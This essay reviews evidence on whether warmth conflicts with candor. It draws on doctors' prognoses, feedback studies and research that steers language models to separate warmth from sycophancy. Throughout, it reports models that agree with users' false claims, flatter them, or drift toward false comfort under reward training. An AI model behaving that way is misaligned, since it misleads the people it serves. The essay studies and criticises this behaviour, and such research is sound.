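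The correlations between cognitive ability and the facets of agreeableness partly cancel out. People who described themselves as not manipulative did slightly better on general knowledge (0.13), while modest people did slightly worse on general mental ability (−0.13). Studies occasionally find a stronger link for the trait as a whole. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* found a correlation of −0.24 between agreeableness and ability, but its agreeableness factor also reflected low hostility and low paranoia, and a single result is weak evidence against 375 others.

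Ability tests compare different people, though, while training a model to be warm is more like making the same person warmer, and there is much less evidence about that. In the dot-judging experiment by Lupoli and colleagues, compassion increased only lies for charity, which is weak evidence that compassion doesn't make perception less accurate, at least for dots.

### Judging news and predicting events

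Someone can do well on an intelligence test and still believe a false headline. Calvillo, Garcia and colleagues (2021) linked personality to how readily people believe fake political news in *Personality factors and self-reported political news consumption predict susceptibility*. If agreeableness makes people more susceptible, it most plausibly does so through trust, as it may in conformity.

But trusting people and gullible people may not be the same. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* describes a study of 472 people that separately measured trust in what others have to teach, mistrust, and credulity, which is a lack of care about whom to believe. Credulous people were slightly worse at telling real news from fake (a correlation of −0.14), and so were mistrustful people (−0.11), who were also a little more likely to take fake news for real. Trusting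 people were no worse than others. Their correlation was 0.07, which isn't statistically significant, and a true correlation much below −0.02 is unlikely with a sample this size.

Too much doubt also causes mistakes. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers on how 194,438 people in 40 countries judged news stories. People rated true stories as more accurate than false ones by a large margin, 1.12 standard deviations. They were better at recognizing false stories as false than true ones as true. A slightly more trusting reader would therefore believe more false stories but also more true ones, and might be no less accurate overall.

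There is even less evidence on forecasting. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collected 89 correlations with forecasting accuracy from 16 papers, and none of the correlations involved agreeableness. The review found that people who do better on tests of reasoning and number skills tend to make better forecasts, with correlations of about 0.09 to 0.34. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Agreeable people are about as intelligent as anyone else, so intelligence doesn't put them at a disadvantage in forecasting.

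Warm people might judge less accurately if they defer too readily to other forecasters, but even that isn't clear. In one study that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, 175 people made forecasts about 11 events. Those who stayed closer to the group's average on some of the questions were more accurate on the rest, with a correlation of 0.44. This doesn't show that copying helps, because good forecasters may have arrived near the average independently. And if everyone copied, the average would contain little useful information. But a forecaster who moves toward the average of people who judged independently will often become more accurate.

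### Doctors and dying patients

None of these tests involves a person the judge cares about. Doctors judge people they care about when they predict how long their own patients will live, and those predictions can be checked.

The best-known study is by Christakis and Lamont (2000). When a new patient entered a participating hospice, they asked the referring doctor how long the patient would live. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within a third of the actual survival time. *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network* reports that only 20% of the predictions met that standard, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. According to *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, the median of the 468 predictions was 77 days, while the patients' median survival was 24 days.

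Doctors who had known the patient longer or seen the patient more recently were less accurate. One would expect the opposite if accuracy depended only on how much a doctor knew about the patient. An obvious explanation is that doctors become attached to people they have treated for years and can't quite believe that they have only weeks to live.

There are other explanations. A doctor who has watched a patient recover from three crises has some reason to expect a fourth recovery. Family doctors may know their patients longest but see fewer deaths from a given cancer than specialists do. The length of a relationship is also a poor measure of warmth, since a doctor can know a patient for years without liking them.

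Part of the optimism may arise because a guess can be too high by more than it can be too low. For a patient who lives 24 days, an accurate prediction has to fall between 16 and 32 days. A doctor can guess too low by 24 days at most, but too high by many months. This wouldn't explain why doctors who knew the patient better made more errors.

Later research also finds that clinicians tend to be optimistic, with exceptions. The systematic review covers 4,511 of clinicians' predictions of survival time, from 17 studies. The median prediction was too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five. The errors ranged from 93 days too long to 86 days too short, and the most pessimistic result came from one of the larger studies, with 739 predictions. Such large underestimates would be surprising if affection for patients were the main influence on these predictions.

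Clinicians also miss many deaths among patients they have only recently met. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* reports a study of 1,833 people with incurable cancer who had recently been referred to palliative care. Doctors and nurses jointly predicted whether each patient would live for days, weeks, or months or longer, and they were right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time. But they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week, and nurses predicted 35%. Clinicians may hope for the best even with new patients, or they may avoid predicting an imminent death until they are nearly certain.

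Researchers have tested the effect of a long relationship far less often than optimism in general, so the claim that closeness causes the error still depends heavily on the study from 2000. Even if the claim is right, it covers only mistakes about the patient's own future. The warm models made more mistakes with sad users on questions unrelated to the user, and the research on prognosis includes no similar finding.

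### Wishful belief or softened reporting

A doctor who gives an optimistic prediction may believe it, or may be softening a worse one. The doctors in Christakis and Lamont's study gave their predictions to researchers, not to patients or families, so they had little reason to soften them. This suggests they believed what they said, although a doctor who had been reassuring a family all week might have repeated the same figure out of habit.

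Lamont and Christakis separated the two more directly in 2001. They asked doctors who had referred cancer patients to hospices for their own best estimate of survival, and for the figure they would give if the patient insisted on one. The systematic review lists 300 of the private estimates, with a median of 75 days against an actual survival of 26 days. The median figure doctors would have given patients was 90 days.

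| | Median |
|---|---|
| What doctors would have told the patient | 90 days |
| What doctors privately estimated | 75 days |
| How long patients lived | 26 days |

Patients who asked would therefore have heard a figure about 64 days too long. Roughly 49 of those days were already in the doctors' private estimates, and doctors added the other 15 when they softened the estimates for patients. Differences between medians are only a rough guide, but they suggest that about three-quarters of the error was in what doctors believed. Similarly, most of the extra generosity in compassionate people's essay ratings was already in their private marks.

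That still doesn't prove that the doctors' beliefs were wishful. They might have honestly misjudged how quickly the disease would progress, in which case a stranger with the same information would have made the same error. To find out, researchers could give the patient's full records to a second doctor of the same specialty and experience who had never met the patient. If the patient's own doctor were more optimistic, and more so the longer the two had known each other, attachment would be a likely cause. The researchers would also have to record what the patient's doctor knew that wasn't in the file.

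Researchers could also pay doctors for accurate predictions, as in the line experiment in Bern, to help show whether doctors believe the figures they give. Their treatment decisions are another clue, since a doctor who starts a treatment that takes two months to work presumably expects the patient to live that long.

How researchers word the question may also matter. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists about 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer. They asked how long the longest-lived 10%, the middle patient and the shortest-lived 10% of *similar* patients would live, rather than how long each patient would live. These estimates were well calibrated. For example, about 10% of the patients died sooner than the doctors' worst-case figure.

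The specialists may have done well because they were thinking about a group rather than an individual. But they had only just met these patients, whose median survival was 12 months, so their results are only loosely comparable with those of the hospice studies. A better test would ask the same doctors to predict both how long a patient will live and the median survival of similar patients, for patients they had known for different lengths of time. Suppose a doctor predicts that Mrs. Hill will live for three months but that half of all patients like her will die within one. Unless the doctor can point to something unusual about her case, the extra two months probably reflect hope. If that gap were larger for patients the doctor had known for years, closeness would be affecting the doctor's judgment despite knowledge of the odds.

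## Whether people can be warm and candid at once

A doctor who privately expects a cancer patient to live 75 days, but would tell her 90, presumably thinks the lower figure would distress her or make her think less of him. If kindness and truth conflict by nature, he is right, and people who are both warm and candid should be rare or worse off for it.

People who are both warm and candid don't seem to be rare. Lupoli and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between compassion and inflated feedback. If that is right, about 44% of the more compassionate half of people would also be in the more candid half, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated. One rating of one essay is a noisy measure of candor, so the real link could be stronger, but even a correlation of 0.5 would leave a third of the more compassionate half in the more candid half. Any harm from candor is harder to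 judge, because speakers often decide what to say by guessing how the listener will take it.

### What people expect honesty to cost

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, tested those guesses. They asked some people to be completely honest in every conversation for three days, others to be kind, and others just to pay attention to how they communicated. Other participants only imagined doing one of these things and predicted how it would go. A press release from the University of Chicago's business school, *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, gives the researchers' definition of honesty as "speaking in accordance with one's own beliefs, thoughts and feelings," which is close to candor.

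Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how to lie* reports that people expected honesty to make them unhappier than kindness would and to strain their relationships. When they spent days being honest, the experience was more pleasant, brought them closer to others and did less harm than they had predicted. They didn't make the same mistake when predicting the effects of kindness or careful communication.

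Speakers might overestimate how well a frank conversation went, so Levine and Cohen also ran two laboratory experiments that included the listeners. In one, people honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them. In the other, people gave negative feedback to someone close to them. The listeners reacted less badly than the speakers had expected.

Dungan (2018) looked for the same error in confrontations. One group recalled being confronted about an issue, and another predicted how someone would react to being confronted about it. The predictions were too negative. A later article on this research, *Surprisingly Good Talk* (2024), attributes people's reluctance to confront each other to misunderstanding the other person.

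These experiments show that people overestimate the harm honesty does, but not that honesty is harmless. A conversation can go better than the speaker feared and still hurt more than a kind lie would have. The people told to be honest were also free to be tactful, and many of their listeners were friends or relatives who had reason to assume they meant well. *Difficult conversations* (2020), a review of such research, notes that speakers dread these talks partly because they see an intractable conflict between being honest and being kind. Their dread is poor evidence that the conflict is as severe as they believe.

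Some of the benefit may also come from *seeming* honest, and a convincing liar could enjoy that part too. Le and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, studied couples in which one partner asked the other to change. Perceived honesty went with better relationships even when partners misjudged how honest the other was being.

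### Criticism with high standards

Testing whether warmth can make criticism easier to accept requires adding warmth without changing the criticism. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) did this with 44 American seventh graders, half of them Black and half White, who had written essays about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, marked the drafts as usual, with suggestions and an average of eight corrections of spelling, punctuation or grammar. The researchers then randomly attached one of two handwritten notes to each essay. One said the teacher was commenting because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." The other said only that the comments were meant to provide feedback.

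The students had about a week to hand in an optional revision. The table shows how many did, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Neutral note | High-standards note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 3 of 11 (27%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| White students | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Yeager and colleagues adjusted for gender, teacher and first-draft quality, and put the rates for Black students at 17% and 71%. The effect looks smaller in the raw counts, where the gap is four students. By a simple test, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five, although the adjusted difference was only just statistically significant. A second experiment also supports the idea, finding that the high-standards note improved the final drafts as well.

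The note apparently worked by changing what the criticism meant to students. A Black student who suspects a White teacher of bias may take a page of corrections as contempt, and the note offers a better explanation. In earlier laboratory studies that Yeager and colleagues describe, opening with praise didn't help Black students respond to criticism. Neither did mentioning high standards without assuring students that they could meet them, or giving the assurance without the standards. General friendliness wasn't enough because it didn't address the students' worry.

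Flattery can be less kind than candor. Teachers often overpraise mediocre work, especially by minority students, and a student who notices may conclude that the teacher expects little of them.

The method depends on encouragement that is believable. The researchers included only students with average grades of B or C, since a failing student would have doubted the note. The notes also weren't perfectly candid. The teachers had written both sets in advance, without knowing who would get which, so "I know that you can reach them" wasn't a judgment about the student who read it. And the experiment measured whether students acted on criticism, not whether they found the teacher warm.

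### Bad news from a doctor

A weak essay can improve, but a doctor can't honestly promise improvement to a patient who has run out of treatments. The doctor can still change how they deliver the news. *Compassion*, a review of the healthcare literature, includes a trial by Fogarty and colleagues in which people who saw a video of a doctor with about 40 seconds of added expressions of compassion found the doctor more compassionate and felt less anxious. In *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, 1,025 emergency patients reported which of 27 things their doctor had done. Careful listening, which doesn't require a doctor to distort the truth, had the strongest link to perceived compassion.

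The National Cancer Institute's *Communication in Cancer Care (PDQ®)* links good communication to both lower anxiety and a better understanding of the prognosis, so comfort and information can improve together. These are benefits of good communication in general, so they don't show how much a course in breaking bad news adds.

Candor also doesn't seem to make patients less satisfied in ordinary practice. *First impressions*, a study of first appointments with cancer specialists, found that patients who had heard their prognosis were neither more nor less satisfied than those who hadn't. But some of the patients who didn't hear it had asked not to, so the two groups may have been equally satisfied because patients in both got what they wanted.

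A randomized trial removes that problem. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 people with advanced cancer two four-minute videos of a doctor talking to a patient who was too ill to benefit from more treatment. One doctor told her plainly that there were no further options, while the other spoke vaguely of treatments she might have if she got stronger. The actors playing the doctors used the same posture, made five empathic statements each, and swapped roles for half the viewers.

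Viewers rated each doctor on scales such as warm or cold and caring or uncaring, for a total between 0 and 50, where lower scores mean more compassion. These are the medians.

| | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| More hopeful doctor | 19 | 10 |
| Less hopeful doctor | 26 | 17 |

Patients rated a doctor about 7 points less compassionate when he gave bad news, whichever video they saw first. If you picked one viewer at random from each group after the first video, the one who had seen the hopeful doctor would have rated their doctor as more compassionate about 65% of the time. When asked to choose, 57 patients preferred the hopeful doctor, 22 preferred the other and 21 had no preference.

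This is the best evidence that candor makes a person seem somewhat less warm even when it is delivered well. The less hopeful doctor didn't come across as cold, since his scores were near or slightly better than the middle of the scale. But they were worse than his colleague's, even though he had expressed as much empathy. A doctor can make up the difference by being kinder than the colleague who offers false hope, but if both are equally skilled, the one with better news will probably seem warmer, as in the polite speech model.

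The order of the videos affected the scores slightly more than the news did. Patients who saw the hopeful doctor first gave him a median of 19 and then gave the less hopeful doctor 17. Lower scores mean more compassion, so they found the less hopeful doctor at least as compassionate. Tanco and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear a painful subject more than once before they can accept it. Other video studies haven't always found this order effect, but if it is real, results from a single conversation exaggerate how much candor lowers a doctor's perceived compassion over a longer relationship.

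Saying nothing may do harm too, since a patient whose doctor avoids discussing the illness gets neither hope nor information. Chicago Booth describes research by Emma Levine in which speakers often thought silence was better than a comforting lie, while the people they wanted to protect preferred the lie.

### Choosing an honest adviser

People may like hearing good news and still want advisers who would tell them when the news is bad. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, Cantarero and Białek (2025) ran two studies with 886 people in the United States. Participants read about two cooks, one who takes criticism well and one who takes it badly, who had each made a poor dish. Four advisers privately told each cook either that the dish was good or that it wasn't.

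In the first study, participants rated the advisers from 1 to 7. In the second, they chose an adviser to judge a dish made by themselves, by someone else, or by someone who struggles with criticism.

| Adviser | Morality | Trustworthiness | Chosen for oneself | Chosen for someone else | Chosen for a fragile person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both | 4.77 | 5.53 | 59% | 64% | 52% |
| Lies to both | 5.21 | 3.70 | 17% | 12% | 22% |
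| Lies only to the fragile cook | 5.06 | 4.19 | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| Lies only to the resilient cook | 3.73 | 3.38 | 10% | 14% | 6% |

Participants rated the constant flatterer as more moral than the honest adviser, but much of that difference may reflect warmth, because two of the four items on the morality scale were ratings of how empathetic and how peaceful the adviser was. When Cantarero and Białek looked only at how good each adviser was, they found no real difference between the honest one (5.00) and the flatterer (4.91).

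Most participants chose the honest adviser, whatever they thought of his morals. The preference was weaker when the cook was fragile, but 58% still picked someone who would tell the truth, while about 42% picked someone who would lie, counting both kinds of kind liar. In the earlier experiment by Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues, where participants had to give the verdict themselves, 55% lied to fragile cooks. People may want others to hear the truth more than they want to say it themselves, though the samples and questions differ.

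As in that experiment, no adviser offered criticism that was both honest and kind, and one who did might have been even more popular. But the choice was hypothetical, with little at stake, and someone waiting for a real verdict might be less willing to hear criticism.

In several experiments in *Prosocial Lies* (2014), however, people who experienced or observed a lie that benefited someone trusted the liar more. The experiments measured trust with a game in which one player hands over money and hopes the other will return a fair share. The two results are compatible, because a player in that game relies on the other person's generosity, whereas a cook who wants to improve relies on the critic's word.

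*Unconditional Honesty* (2023) reports that people often consider an individual lie ethical if it is kind, but still prefer honesty as a general policy. In an example of such a lie from Chicago Booth's article, most people would tell a colleague the day before a presentation that his suit is ugly, but many would lie if he were already wearing it and had nothing else to put on.

### What a rater can see

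Most participants in the cooking study chose the honest adviser, while most of the cancer patients who had a preference chose the hopeful doctor. More patients also rated the hopeful doctor trustworthy (63, compared with 39 for the frank doctor). Cancer is far more frightening than a failed dish, so the patients may have valued hope more. Another important difference is that participants in the cooking study were told both dishes were bad, so they knew who was lying, whereas nobody told the patients that the hope was unjustified.

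In a follow-up trial, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*, Tanco, Azhar and colleagues (2017) had 128 people with advanced cancer watch a hopeful or less hopeful doctor and then read that the patient had got worse. After learning that events had proved the hopeful doctor wrong, they rated his compassion about as highly as before, but were less willing to choose him for themselves or their families. Some of this reluctance was probably a reaction to the sad ending, because their overall impression of the less hopeful doctor also fell.

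A person rating a chatbot's replies is usually in the same position as the patients in the first trial. The rater sees one exchange, often can't tell which reply is true, and never learns what happened to the user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on the patients' choices, leaving out those with no preference, would score the hopeful message about 0.95 higher than the frank one. Optimizing a chatbot for that score would push it toward false comfort. A reward model trained on what people in the cooking study wanted for themselves would instead push it toward candor, because it would score the honest adviser about 1.26 higher than the constant flatterer.

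These numbers come from different people facing very different news, so they can't show that any one person would make both choices. Chatbot users' preference for sycophantic replies also suggests that some people want agreement even from a source they could return to. To separate the possible reasons, researchers could ask the same people to compare a comforting false reply from one chatbot with a kind, accurate reply from another, before and after learning which is true. The participants would then choose which chatbot to consult for the next year. If they switched to the accurate reply once they knew it was true, developers would need better-informed raters. If they switched only when choosing a chatbot, developers would need to ask raters which chatbot they would keep consulting, as well as which single reply they prefer.

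## Whether warmth and sycophancy can be separated inside a model

Raters who prefer kind corrections can only help if a model can be warm without agreeing. If warmth and agreement come from the same internal process, strengthening one will strengthen the other, no matter which answers raters prefer. Researchers can test this by altering a model's activations directly and checking whether one trait changes without the other.

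### How steering vectors work and overlap

To compute a steering vector for warmth, researchers record a model's activations at one layer (one of its successive stages of processing) for many warm replies and many cold ones, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean(warm) − mean(cold)

They then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. A positive multiple should make the reply warmer and a negative one colder. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated version that needs only the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and generates the contrasting replies itself.

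Two steering vectors overlap if they point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If activations had only two numbers, a warmth vector of (1, 0) and a sycophancy vector of (0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving the activations 10 units away from sycophancy would change them by (−6, −8), which would also move them 6 units away from warmth.

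Orthogonalization removes this overlap by subtracting the part of the sycophancy vector that lies along the warmth axis. This leaves (0, 0.8), and pushing the model in that direction doesn't change its position on the warmth axis.

Overlap between trait vectors is only a rough guide to the side effects of steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, but steering toward nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. Overlap also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports pairs of traits that are nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), removing the overlap by making all the personality vectors perpendicular to one another substantially weakened their effects.

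### Cutting sycophancy in Llama 2

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered warmth and sycophancy together in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. For the warmth vector, they had newer models write 1,000 sets of replies that ranged from very cold to very warm but were meant to keep the same facts and the same degree of agreement with the user. They used only the coldest and warmest replies from each set. They built the sycophancy vector from questions in which the user states an opinion about language research.

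The model then chose between two replies to each test question. The scores below are the percentage of questions on which it chose the sycophantic reply or the very warm one, so 50 means no preference.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, with the plain vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalized | 51.5 | 42.0 |
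| Both, orthogonalized and set to a target level | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Cutting sycophancy stopped the model from favoring the user's opinion, but it also made the model favor the very cold reply almost three times in four. Those replies were written to sound rejecting or contemptuous.

Adding warmth, by contrast, did not change sycophancy. Overlap can't explain this asymmetry, because the cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions. A more likely reason is that the model already favored the sycophantic reply 85% of the time, so there was little room for an increase. Steering toward warmth also had a weak effect, raising warmth by only 4.5 points, whereas steering against sycophancy lowered sycophancy by 39. When the researchers had already cut sycophancy to 46%, adding warmth raised it to 51.5%. That rise may be chance, but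 it is consistent with warmth increasing sycophancy when there is room. Steering toward coldness would be a better test, since sycophancy had plenty of room to fall.

Orthogonalization recovered about 16 of the 35 points of warmth that the model lost when the researchers cut sycophancy, while adding the plain warmth vector recovered only 3.5. Even with orthogonalization, the model was still much colder than before, and Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that some of the loss is tied to sycophancy itself.

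Their method may also not remove all of the overlap between warmth and sycophancy. It describes each activation by one coordinate for warmth and one for sycophancy, changes the coordinates, and converts the result back. Under the paper's formulas, changing the sycophancy coordinate still adds or subtracts the original sycophancy vector, including the part that lies along warmth. The gain would then come from better choosing how far to move each activation, not from using a sycophancy vector that contains less warmth.

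When the researchers plotted the examples on the warmth and sycophancy axes, the region for warm, non-sycophantic text was nearly empty, even though they had designed the warm replies to belong there. Sycophantic examples also stayed close to cold ones after orthogonalization. The researchers think this helps explain why reducing sycophancy reduces warmth, but a link between sycophancy and coldness would suggest that reducing sycophancy increases warmth. The warmth and sycophancy examples came from different sources and covered different subjects, which may partly explain the plot. Very warm replies were also longer than very cold ones in about 80% of the sets, so the warmth vector may partly represent length.

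All of this comes from one old model. The researchers repeated some of their other experiments on Qwen3-8B, but not the one on warmth.

### Steering toward happiness and love

Researchers can also look for directions that represent emotions. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Geometry of Yes*, an independent study posted on the forum LessWrong, builds on that research. According to the post, directions for concepts such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy. Suppressing positive emotion made Claude less sycophantic but harsher.

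The post reports similar experiments on Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Its emotion vectors came from 600 short stories per emotion. The test prompts included delusions, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and claims about code. Another model classified each reply by whether it endorsed the user's claim and whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh.

Steering toward a blend of the happy, loving and proud vectors made both models warmer and more sycophantic. This differs from the Llama 2 result, probably in part because these models started with sycophancy rates of only about 20% and 17%, which left room for an increase. The vectors also differed. A story about a loving character may contain much acceptance and harmony, which the matched warm and cold replies were designed to exclude.

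Steering Qwen away from positive emotion made it less sycophantic and somewhat harsher, as it did with Claude, but Gemma didn't become harsh at any setting. Pushing a model away from affection therefore doesn't necessarily make it harsh.

*The Geometry of Yes* tested whether affectionate text makes models sycophantic because it also contains a wish to please. It combined vectors for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into one. The combined vector overlapped heavily with the positive-emotion vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, and steering toward it raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. The combined vector no longer raised sycophancy once the part it shared with positive emotion was subtracted. The positive-emotion vector still raised sycophancy after the part it shared with the combined vector was subtracted.

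Replies stayed warm under steering with the leftover people-pleasing vector, and the post presents this as a promising way to reduce sycophancy without making a model cold. In Qwen, though, the sycophancy rate with this vector was about 18%, hardly below the 20% without steering. This is stronger evidence that some steering changes neither warmth nor sycophancy than that this vector reduces sycophancy. The vector for happiness, love and pride, which is closest to what most people mean by affection, raised sycophancy even without the people-pleasing part.

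### Separating agreement from praise

A model that agreed less across the board would become less accurate when the user was right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, therefore looked for separate directions in a model's activations for three behaviors. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, such as "18 − 12 = 5", when the model answers correctly if asked neutrally. Genuine agreement is confirming a true claim. Sycophantic praise is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the claim is true. Using examples from arithmetic and simple facts, they varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently.

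In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The model therefore represents agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one, even when its replies look the same. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout the layers.

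Steering could also change the behaviors one at a time. The table shows the average change in the targeted behavior, in percentage points. The number in parentheses is the largest change in either of the other two behaviors, also averaged.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
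| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The effects remained selective when the researchers first removed the directions for the other two behaviors. The separation was weaker but still clear on harder questions about common misconceptions, where steering sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed the others.

Praise is the closest of the three to warmth, but it differs from sympathy, and Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't study emotional validation. They also inserted the praise into the replies, so the praise vector may partly detect stock phrases. Real flattery is most common on subjects other than arithmetic. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning, compared with 0.3% of its replies about chemistry. A direction learned from arithmetic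 may therefore not control flattery about someone's ethics.

A cruder vector can also reduce honest agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built one for Llama-3-8B by subtracting the average activations for agreement from those for disagreement, without distinguishing sycophantic from genuine agreement. The evaluation gave the model both sides of each topic. On some matters of taste, the unsteered model agreed with both, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering reduced agreement on such topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

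The activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement, but the steering vector overlapped equally with both. So even when a model's activations distinguish two behaviors, a particular vector may not affect them separately. Buchan also steered at an early layer, and in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments the early layers hardly separated the two. A test using only false claims would have missed the damage, because it would have counted every reduction in agreement as an improvement.

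### Different models, different directions

A model's agreement with false claims and its agreement with opinions may not even share a direction. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) created conversations in which the assistant corrects a false claim or declines to endorse an opinion, and the user then pushes back. They computed one vector from the factual conversations and another from those about opinions.

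In Gemma-3-12B, the opinion and factual vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other's kind of conversation as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. Llama's opinion vector could change the rate at which the model gave in about opinions by 59 percentage points, but its factual vector could change it by only 19. Using the two vectors separately reduced that rate to 7% without spoiling the replies, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

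This makes the Llama 2 result harder to apply to factual errors. Ogasawara and colleagues took their sycophancy vector from opinions, so its overlap with warmth may do little to explain why a warm model tells someone that the Earth is flat. It also means that warmth and sycophancy could be closely linked in one model and nearly independent in another.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that several combinations of personality traits can each produce sycophancy. One combination adds the HEXACO facets of flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, producing a model that accommodates others, responds to their feelings and doesn't probe what they say. Another combines social self-esteem and patience with low modesty, which is closer to strategic flattery. If they are right, a developer could remove the trait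 that causes the sycophancy and keep the others.

The evidence so far is slight. In small Llama and Qwen models, the sycophancy vector overlapped most with extraversion, not with agreeableness. It also overlapped with Honesty-Humility, which is odd because flatterers are supposed to score low on that scale. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty may explain this overlap. These results show only similarities between vectors, and Jain and colleagues leave testing whether the recipes produce sycophancy to later work.

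### Control in a laboratory and ordinary training

Perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behavior. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models toward the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, using vectors that other researchers had made for general role-playing. These vectors were nearly perpendicular to one built for sycophancy, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Yet on average they reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen3-32B. Part of the effect in Qwen may have come from simply disturbing the model, since random vectors also reduced its sycophancy somewhat, but this explains little of the effect in Gemma. Later layers can evidently turn different steering vectors into the same change in behavior. A warmth vector that is perpendicular to the sycophancy vector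 might therefore still increase sycophancy.

The same experiment gives some reason to think warmth and sycophancy can be separated. Steering Gemma toward the role of a peacekeeper or collaborator didn't reliably make it more sycophantic, even though models agree with users more when playing agreeable characters. The Qwen results can't confirm this, because Qwen already gave sycophantic answers 84% of the time and the researchers ended up steering it away from both roles.

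Ordinary assistants also show that training can produce empathy without making sycophancy equally prominent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models expressed empathy strongly without any steering. Sycophancy wasn't one of their defaults, but steering amplified it easily. However, the researchers used different questions for each trait, and tested empathy on questions from imaginary patients. The models may be empathetic when someone is lonely and accurate when someone asks a factual question, yet still agree with a lonely person who is wrong about a fact. Also, gpt-oss-20b judged all the replies, including its own.

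The larger problem is that fine-tuning gives researchers less control than steering does. A researcher who steers a model chooses the direction and can remove any part that overlaps with sycophancy. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters in whatever way best reproduces the examples, and reinforcement learning changes them in whatever way raises the reward. Both can also change other traits unless the data or the reward discourages it.

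In the two-number example, training on warm replies might move the activations along the warmth vector, (1, 0). Each unit of that movement also moves them 0.6 units toward sycophancy. Moving one unit along (0.8, −0.6) instead adds 0.8 units of warmth and leaves sycophancy unchanged. If the warm examples never disagree with anyone, both directions would fit them, so training on them would do little to favor the second. Including warm corrections would favor it. The model that Shi and colleagues rewarded for empathy became less honest, but there may have been a direction that would have made it more empathetic without that loss.

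Separable directions are therefore evidence against the strongest claim of an inherent conflict, that a model can't become warmer without becoming more sycophantic. But they don't show that a company training a friendlier chatbot will get warmth without sycophancy. Even in the laboratory, the evidence that sycophancy can be separated from praise is much stronger than the evidence that it can be separated from warmth.

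The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm would provide a more direct test. Researchers could measure how far the training had moved their activations along a factual sycophancy vector, then steer them back by the same amount. If the models stopped endorsing users' false beliefs and human raters still found them warm, warmth and sycophancy would be separable even in models where training had increased both. Researchers should also check whether steering removes the models' errors on plain questions. If those errors remained, they would need an explanation other than sycophancy.

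## Whether today's models can be warm and truthful in conversation

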